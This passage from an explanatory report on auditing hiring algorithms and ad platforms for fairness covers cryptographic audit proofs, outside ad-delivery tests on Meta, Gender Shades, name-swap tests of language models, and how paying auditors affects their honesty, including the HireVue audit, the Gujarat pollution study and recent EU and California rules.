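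Their first result is that the data must be secret. A company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. This rules out the public datasets on which researchers commonly test fairness methods.

Secrecy alone isn't enough, though. In experiments with census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, a simulated company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. On an easy task, detecting whether a person was smiling, the amount it could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor collected more cases. On harder tasks, it could still hide some unfairness when the auditor had 5,000 cases. Even honest companies' models make many mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate mistakes, and a dishonest company can use that tolerance to hide unfairness.

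Predicting who will be good at a job is much harder than spotting a smile. Employers also rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor of hiring tools would probably struggle to find reference data.

### Proof that a committed model gave the answers

Cryptography can bind a company to one model without making the company reveal it. The company first gives the auditor a commitment, which is a code computed from the model. The code discloses nothing about the model's weights, but the company cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. The company can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a particular answer came from the committed model and reveals nothing else.

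*FairProof* (2024) combines the two so that a customer can verify that the company uses the same model for every prediction. But the method was slow, taking around four minutes per query for a tiny neural network with 130 parameters (the numbers that a model learns), according to Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) in *OATH*.

OATH leaves most of the work until later. When a customer gets a decision, the auditor receives a sealed record of the question and the answer, which adds about a quarter of a second. At the audit, the company has to show that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below an agreed limit. The auditor draws $\nu$ records from each group at random, and the company must prove that its committed model really gave those answers. If cheating has moved the measured gap by $\varepsilon$, the chance of catching the company is at least

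$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 records from each group, a company that had moved the gap by one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion. If it had moved the gap by a quarter of a point, it would escape detection just under 1% of the time.

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so these 7,600 checks work as well for ten million applicants as for 10,000. Under the bound of Verma and colleagues, the auditor must check more people as the population grows, because their model has the company learn which answers the auditor has checked and then change the rest. In OATH, the company has given and sealed every answer before anyone knows which ones the auditor will pick.

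An auditor could use this idea without cryptography. Employers could file each recommendation with an outside body on the day they receive it, and the auditor could draw her sample from that archive. She would learn how the tool had treated real applicants, but not whether a single model had made all the recommendations.

The proofs are becoming practical for models of moderate size. An OATH audit of a simple model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof that took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, which is still far smaller than a large language model. It calculates fairness from the weights and some aggregate facts about the inputs, without a specific dataset.

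### What the proofs leave open

A valid proof can still give a false impression. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, although some of the papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict. Most schemes certify only how the model behaves on the audit data. In one experiment, the cryptography worked as designed, but the model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source.

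To prevent this, the company should commit to its model first, and the auditor should then test it on fresh data not used to build it. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing the test data if the company learned much of it during the audit. A yearly audit would therefore need a new set each year, which is expensive when the data are recordings of thousands of people playing games.

OATH avoids this problem by auditing real decisions, but it assumes that customers describe themselves truthfully, that nobody invents customers and that the parties don't collude. Franzese and colleagues defend the last assumption by citing the severe legal penalties for collusion between companies and regulators. That assumption is harder to defend in hiring, because the vendor's customer is the employer, which may want a clean result as much as the vendor does.

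The calculation also requires data on each person's group, which hiring records often lack and a proof cannot supply. The proof covers only the software's recommendations, so it would not detect a manager who ignored the recommendations for women.

At best, an auditor can certify that one committed model gave a certain set of past answers, and that the gap among people of known race or sex was no larger than a stated figure. If the vendor updates the model, the vendor has to commit to the new version and the auditor has to start again. Nobody can certify the gap among next year's applicants in advance, because it will depend partly on who they are.

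Few companies will face such a test soon. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulation does not yet provide for zero-knowledge proofs, which is one reason they prefer a method that needs only ordinary queries.

### How often companies deceive auditors

There is little public evidence of deliberate fairwashing. The two papers on detecting it mention a few cases, all from social media. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match what users saw in the app. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also mention inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. Researchers found inconsistencies in data they received from Meta through a project called Social Science One. Another study with Meta examined whether Facebook's recommendations polarise people. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that critics later found the algorithm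 had behaved differently before and during the research.

None of these cases establishes intent. A faulty export or a routine update could also make two sources disagree, and a company may change its algorithm during a study for unrelated reasons. None of the cases involved a fairness audit of a hiring tool.

Deception may be more common than these discrepancies suggest. They came to light because somebody had a second source to compare, whereas New York's auditors usually work from records that the employer or vendor supplies. If a company successfully deceived one of these auditors, the report would look like any other clean report.

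## Tests made without the company's permission

Some testers pose as ordinary applicants or customers, because a company can't run a special model for an auditor it doesn't know is there. But these testers see only what any other applicant or customer would see.

### Invented applicants

The oldest method is to send employers applications that are alike except for the name. In the best-known test, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 CVs. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with typically White names and 6.5% of those with typically Black names, a ratio of 0.67. In the later test of 108 Fortune 500 firms, the contact rate was roughly 25% and the gap was about 2 percentage points.

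The tester controls the whole application, so if the gap in replies is too large to be chance, the names caused it. She sees only whether anyone replies, so she can't tell whether software or a manager made the decision, and she learns nothing about the interviews real applicants would go on to have.

### Buying the same audience twice

An advertising platform is easier to test because anyone with a payment card can buy ads. On Facebook, which Meta owns, an advertiser chooses the text, image, budget and audience. The platform auctions each available ad space and picks the winner partly by predicting who will respond to each ad. A tester can change only the text or image, keep the budget and chosen audience the same, and see who receives each version.

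Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on such tests for *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The people who saw the lumber industry ads were 90% male and 72% White. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85% women, and those who saw the taxi driver ads were 75% Black.

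Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers had to infer race from location. North Carolina's public voter rolls record race, so a tester can upload a list containing only Black voters from Raleigh and only White voters from Charlotte, then count each viewer in Raleigh as Black and each viewer in Charlotte as White. Repeating the test with the cities swapped shows whether a difference in who saw the ad came from location rather than race.

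An uneven audience doesn't prove much by itself, since more Black users may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been bidding more for White users. In the housing tests, some ads reached an audience that was 72% Black, but so did a plain ad that linked to Google. Better evidence comes from comparing them with other housing ads, which ran at the same time and targeted the same people but reached an audience that was only 51% Black.

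To investigate the cause, Ali and colleagues made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. Ads with invisible "masculine" pictures still reached more men than ads with invisible "feminine" ones. Users could hardly have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically. Identical ads also reached audiences that were over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones, which suggests that women cost more to reach.

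*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) paired ads for jobs that needed similar qualifications at companies with different shares of women in their workforces. Differences in qualifications, such as being able to drive, were therefore unlikely to explain differences in who saw the ads. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. On Facebook, the two ads in a pair reached significantly different shares of women in all nine trials.

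On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials showed a significant difference, and nine tests of a fair system would produce at least one about a third of the time. This result favors LinkedIn, but it is weaker than it looks because LinkedIn hid the location of between 31% and 44% of the views, and the researchers inferred viewers' sex from location. In one trial, women made up 49% of the identifiable audience for the Domino's ad and 54% for Instacart's. With so few identifiable viewers, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

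*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public one that also offered online degrees and was not very selective. Black students make up 25% of the student body at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. When the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five.

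For Strayer University and Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points in a test with neutral pictures and 11 points in a test with pictures of students' faces from the colleges' own ads. An advertiser who wanted a balanced audience would not have got one, and might never have known, because Meta doesn't report the audience's race.

None of these tests reveals the score that Meta gave each user or the reason for it. They also cover only the ads that the researchers bought. Ali and colleagues cautioned that they couldn't draw conclusions about housing or job ads in general.

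The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025 over the delivery of college ads, based on allegations drawn from the college study, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads*. In July 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, refused to dismiss the case, the group's lawyers announced in the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

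### The settlement over housing ads

The federal government had already sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022, alleging that the company's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who saw them. The two sides settled at once. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

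Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. While a housing ad is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people who could have. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days, and $d_g$ is the group's share of the views of this ad, the "variance" is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but the ad's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance (not the statistical measure of that name) is 0.1, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the two sets of shares closer together. Users report their sex to Meta, which estimates their race from surname and postcode.

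The settlement doesn't require every ad to meet a limit. It sets the percentage of housing ads that must have a variance of at most 10%, and a lower percentage that must stay within 5%. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 views:

| Measure | Target, January to April 2023 | Meta's result | Later target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
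| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed, and the Justice Department accepted, as the independent reviewer. It recalculated every percentage, and its results matched Meta's reported figures exactly. The match is evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but shows little else, because Guidehouse applied Meta's formula to Meta's own totals for each ad.

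Guidehouse went further in one check. It invented a set of users and ads, had Meta process them, and compared Meta's results with its own. Meta adds random noise to its estimates of race to protect users' privacy, and in this test the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%. For one invented ad, the variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. The noise made Meta look worse on average, so it doesn't explain how Meta met its targets. But it would make it hard for an outsider to prove that a reported figure was wrong.

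### Testing the repair from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Unlike Guidehouse, they ran their own ads, each once with the system on and once with it off. They turned it on by labelling the ad as a housing ad. Meta requires that label on real housing ads, so they used ads that could also run without it, including ads for a hair product, golf and colleges. They tested six ads for two traits (race and sex) with three audiences, which made 36 pairs, and spent $20 on each ad.

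By the settlement's measure, the system worked. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 when it was used. There was less variance by sex to reduce, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

This finding may be circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that had the system on. Those ads would then be close to the baseline almost automatically. But the finding probably holds, because the researchers also estimated how many people on their lists had Meta accounts, and that gave nearly the same shares (43% Black, against 42% by the first method).

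With the system on, however, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, it reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared, so Meta had reduced the disparity partly by showing the ad to fewer people. When the researchers instead split the budget equally between Black men, Black women, White men and White women and ran four separate ads, they generally reached more people in every group for the same money.

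For this report's main subject, the more important result concerns job ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, without publishing any targets for them. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label:

| Label on the ad | Black share of the audience | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
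| Jobs or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |

The system did far less where no settlement required it. This finding comes from one product and three audiences, so the test would be worth repeating with other ads. But the difference between the labels is large, and an employer who read that Meta applied the same system to job ads would have expected the same result.

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so if 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance by sex is zero. It also counts every ad equally, no matter how many views it gets. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race without changing how it delivers the ads that get most of the views. The researchers have no evidence that Meta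 did this, and they couldn't have detected it with $20 ads.

The Justice Department announced when it agreed to the targets that court oversight of the settlement would last until June 27, 2026. Outsiders can keep running tests by buying ads for as long as Meta sells them.

### Scraped pages and donated data

A tester can also collect what a website shows to the public. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names and found that ads suggesting an arrest record appeared more often with names given mainly to Black babies. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues used automated browsers and found that Google accounts set to "female" received fewer ads for high-paying jobs. The testers controlled the search or the profile and recorded the page, but they couldn't see the auction that selected the ads. Imana and colleagues point out that neither study could therefore separate the platform's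 choices from those of competing advertisers.

Scraping doesn't reveal what a platform shows to real people with years of history on it. To study that, researchers ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the ads they see. Researchers control almost nothing in these studies. Volunteers differ from other users, and their records don't include ads the platform didn't show them, so a woman's records won't contain a job ad that was shown only to men.

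Advertisers can contribute data too. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses through Google. They found that the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. They needed the agency's cooperation but not Google's. Google had no gender label for some users, and people with little online history, who are more often poor, are more likely to be unlabelled. An advertiser who corrected the imbalance by targeting only users labelled "male" or "female" would have excluded everyone without a label.

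### Gender Shades

Some companies sell direct access to a model, which lets a tester choose the inputs and read the outputs. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), is the most influential test of this kind. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin tone and sex, and sent them to commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex. The programs were wrong for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men and for between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

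Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study hadn't named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first study had released new versions, and all three had improved. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't tested, had error rates about as high as the other three had started with. Public embarrassment probably helped the three improve, and people often cite these results as proof that it works. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so the follow-up can't show how much they had changed. It also used the same photographs as the first study, and companies that knew about them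 may have improved more on these faces than on others.

IBM had meanwhile announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, from its own test on similar photographs. The outside figure was nearly five times as high. Both could be correct, since the photographs and settings differed, but a customer who had only IBM's number would have thought the product much more accurate than the outside test suggested.

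Later testing suggests that the problem went well beyond these companies. In 2019 NIST, the federal agency whose results contradicted IntelliVision's claims, tested 189 algorithms that match faces to identities rather than guess sex. Many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as White ones, though some of the most accurate showed little difference. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering to guess people's sex from photographs.

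### Why name-swap tests of language models disagree

Researchers now send invented CVs to language models instead of to employers. A model answers in seconds and takes up no recruiter's time, so the tests can be very large, but their results conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several such tests. In one, the models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and Black women most of all. In another, which used 750,000 prompts, the models favoured White women.

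Part of the explanation is that the models changed. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations, so a study of a 2023 model and a study of a 2026 model can report opposite biases and both be right. They also found that models that favoured Black names tended to favour women's names, and that the only model that favoured White names also favoured men's.

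The form of the question also matters. The pain-management paper describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. They announced 36 comparisons in advance, and none showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

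A test's result can depend on whether the model scores CVs against a cutoff or ranks them against each other. Suppose a model scores a CV 8.1 under one name and 8.0 under another. If everyone above 7 gets an interview, both versions pass and the test shows no gap. If the model has to rank the two versions, it may put the same name first every time, and the test shows what looks like total discrimination. Which result applies to an employer depends on how its own software uses the model.

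An average can also hide differences that cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs with different names on them. The facts in the summaries hardly changed, but the words of praise or doubt sometimes did, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the differences shifted decisions in both directions more than they consistently disadvantaged one group. If changing the name gets 50 people in 1,000 hired and another 50 rejected, the selection rate stays the same even though the result changed for 100 people.

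In all these tests, researchers give a public model instructions they wrote themselves. They cannot see the employer's instructions, its cut-off or the version of the model it rents.

### Terms of service and closed doors

Researchers can test a company's system without its permission and without breaking any rules. Imana and colleagues, for example, registered as ordinary advertisers, followed the platforms' terms, and linked every ad to a real job. But many websites forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, and researchers long worried that breaking such terms could be a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

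Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics with its permission, were among the researchers who challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They wanted to post fake jobs and fake applicants on hiring sites to test whether the sites discriminated. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal court in Washington decided that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. It dismissed the case because the researchers' plans therefore no longer put them at risk of prosecution under the act. Other courts don't have to follow that decision. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, but did not decide whether a contract can ever set the limits of lawful access.

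A researcher who is safe from prosecution can still face a lawsuit. hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, did well in the appeals court on the hacking law but then lost to LinkedIn in 2022 on a breach of contract claim. A university's lawyers may reasonably decide that a study isn't worth that risk.

Companies can also block researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited users' privacy and its obligations under an FTC order. Sam Levine, then at the FTC, replied publicly that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Three years later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how public posts spread, and its replacement is open to fewer people. EU law now gives some researchers a right to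 platform data.

Outsiders don't have accounts on most hiring software. The tool runs behind the employer's application page, so a tester who applied under invented names would receive only an invitation or a rejection. To see the tool's recommendations, she would need an employer willing to share them, as the state agency shared its Google results, and the employer's contract with the vendor may forbid that.

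## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A tester who works without the vendor's permission has no obligations to the vendor but sees little of its hiring tool. An auditor the vendor hires can see much more, on terms the vendor has agreed to. How much our applicant can trust the audit's result depends partly on those terms.

### What the contract decides

A company usually picks its own auditor, which can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool is borderline, and 30% of auditors would pass it because of reasonable differences in method. A company that picks an auditor at random has a 30% chance of a pass. If it keeps an auditor who passes the tool and replaces one who fails it, its chance of having a pass rises to 51% by the second year, 66% by the third and 83% by the fifth, even though the tool hasn't changed.

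The client also has a say in what the auditor examines. Pymetrics and its Northeastern auditors agreed in advance to leave out combined groups such as Black women, who later turned out to fare badly. The client normally supplies the data too, and auditors in New York complained that they struggled to get it.

Some clients also want control over the audit report. *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (The Markup, 2021) reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, had turned down audits because the client demanded to review them before release. At the time, nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports, so auditors couldn't learn from each other's work. Pymetrics accepted better terms. It had to pay its auditors' university before seeing the findings, and its later agreement with Bommasani and colleagues gave it no veto.

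For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Only 1% of respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The researchers recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors. People who sell audits have an interest in making them compulsory. The survey is also out of date, since it came before New York began enforcing its law and before the European and Californian laws described below took effect.

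### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. By 2019 it faced heavy criticism for analysing applicants' faces. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose founder, Cathy O'Neil, had written a well-known book attacking harmful algorithms. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told HR Brew that the company wanted outside evaluations partly to build trust (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

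ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The tool scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked them. The top candidates went on to an interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA left out the custom assessments that HireVue built for individual clients, and said its review was "not a comprehensive audit".

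ORCAA's auditors mostly asked people how HireVue's tool could fail them. They spoke to HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They also reviewed documents on how HireVue tested its models, then drew up a list of concerns and planned fixes. The report explains HireVue's test for adverse impact with invented pass rates of 75% and 70%, but it gives no measured impact ratio for the tool, so readers have to trust that every assessment met the four-fifths rule. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of its progress on the fixes.

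The audit did prompt some changes. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis during the audit showed that this rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. The report doesn't include the scores these candidates then received, so it's unclear whether the change helped them.

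In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit's conclusion as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA's report covered one use of one product, and its wording was "The assessments", which HireVue replaced with "[HireVue] assessments". This change makes the sentence seem to cover everything HireVue sold. HireVue also called the audited case "representative", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. ORCAA had also written that it encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because there is more to learn from hard ones.

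Anyone who wanted to check this had to accept a legal agreement before reading the eight pages, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit but couldn't quote the relevant passages because he had to agree not to share the document. A critic bound by those terms couldn't print the qualifications next to the most flattering sentence, which HireVue was free to quote in its publicity.

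HireVue rejected the criticism. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. She said the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. The company pointed out that it had made the report available and that its press release specified the case. Engler thought ORCAA had proposed broader examinations and lacked the leverage to get them. O'Neil declined to comment, so the public can't tell who narrowed the audit.

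HireVue's defence on scope is plausible, and the company deserves some credit for commissioning an audit that no law required. But "representative" is hard to reconcile with what its auditor wrote. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that complaints about how the results were released had to do with the lack of legal requirements, and suggested that companies should have to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements.

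In January 2023, HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired DCI Consulting Group to do the bias audits that New York was about to require. Those audits had to include impact ratios.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this proves that being paid by the client changes what auditors report. Testing that would require changing who pays and comparing the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

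Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

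The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
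- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The table gives the results for airborne particles. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Readings just below the legal limit | Old system | New system |
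|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that hadn't chosen it. So the result doesn't come from better auditors joining the new system. Most of the false reports came from the old arrangement rather than from a few dishonest firms.

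About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

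Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped. Paying auditors centrally might have done little on its own, since a plant could still have bribed an auditor whose work nobody checked.

### From chimneys to hiring tools

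Like the auditors in Gujarat, fairness auditors have a motive to please a client who may hire them again. But the Gujarat figures don't show how often fairness auditors act on that motive, because plants there were paying less for reports than the measurements cost, and nobody has run a similar experiment on audits of hiring tools.

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy. New York City's rules bar auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor or employer, but let the client choose and pay the auditor. The city could instead collect a fee from each employer that needs an audit and assign an auditor from an approved list. It would have to match auditors' skills to the tools, because someone who can audit a CV scorer may know little about video interviews.

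Back-checks would work well for catching arithmetic errors. A second auditor would need only minutes to spot the impossible impact ratios in many of New York's published audits. The State Comptroller's review was a kind of back-check, and it found potential violations that the city agency had missed.

The comparison with Gujarat is weaker beyond checking arithmetic, because the colleges there took their own samples from the chimney or the waste pipe. A second fairness auditor would probably get the same file from the same vendor and repeat any error the vendor had put into it. She would need a second source of data to catch a doctored file.

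A pollution reading also has an agreed unit, method and legal limit, whereas two honest fairness auditors can disagree about which groups to compare, whether to combine data from different jobs and how to handle missing answers. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy requires a right answer to check their results against. A regulator could prescribe one method and reward auditors for following it, but the figure it produces may not be the one that matters to an applicant.

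Published impact ratios might cluster just above 0.8 because auditors are biasing their results, or because vendors adjust their models to pass the four-fifths rule. A cluster there would therefore not be enough to show biased auditing. The pile-up of readings just below the limit in Gujarat also had a second possible explanation, since plants could have been cleaning up just enough to comply, and only the back-checks ruled that out.

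Finally, plant owners in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. New York's law has no pass mark, so a more truthful audit there would embarrass an employer and perhaps help a plaintiff, but wouldn't by itself require anyone to change the tool.

### The case for letting the company pay

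A company that pays for an audit has usually decided to cooperate with it. No uninvited tester could have got the access that pymetrics gave the Northeastern team. Staff can explain what a database field means, and may answer more freely if they don't see the auditor as an opponent. ORCAA's discussions led to changes at HireVue, and even Engler accepted that the audit may have helped the company improve.

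Confidentiality is also a legitimate concern, because applicants' records are private and a small vendor's model may be most of what it owns. Chowdhury, who worried about auditors selling easy approval, told VentureBeat that it would be unfair to make companies share all their data and models. A private contract lets one outsider examine them without revealing them to competitors.

An audit can also be quick when the company hires the auditor itself. ORCAA did its work for HireVue in April and May 2020, although its report is dated December. A public scheme would need a budget, a list of auditors and rules for assigning them before the first audit could start.

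When no law requires an audit of a tool, there is often no outside audit unless the company pays for one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review, though it remains hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

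Engler doubts that reputation keeps paid auditors of AI tools honest, the way it is supposed to in accounting. If a company goes bankrupt after years of clean accounts, everyone can see that its auditor failed. But people wrongly rejected by a hiring tool each get a separate letter, and nobody connects the letters to the auditor, who may keep a good reputation for years.

### Platform audits in the European Union

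The EU's Digital Services Act makes companies pay for their own audits but places duties on both the company and the auditor. Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This covers LinkedIn but not ordinary vendors of hiring software. The platform hires the auditor and must give it access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

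The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A platform that gets recommendations has a month to adopt measures or justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report, but may remove confidential parts.

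The audits cover the platform's legal duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. Several gave a negative overall opinion, so paying for an audit did not guarantee a favorable one. But critics complained that auditors often checked whether a platform had a process for assessing risks and seldom tested whether its conclusions were right. An auditor working this way could confirm that a platform had considered discrimination in its job ads without measuring who saw them. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

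### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither law requires a company to have an audit, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* implies otherwise. Illinois went further in July by requiring yearly outside audits for major developers of the most advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

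The first law, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must disclose their procedures and the standards they apply, but they don't have to pass an exam or prove a minimum amount of experience.

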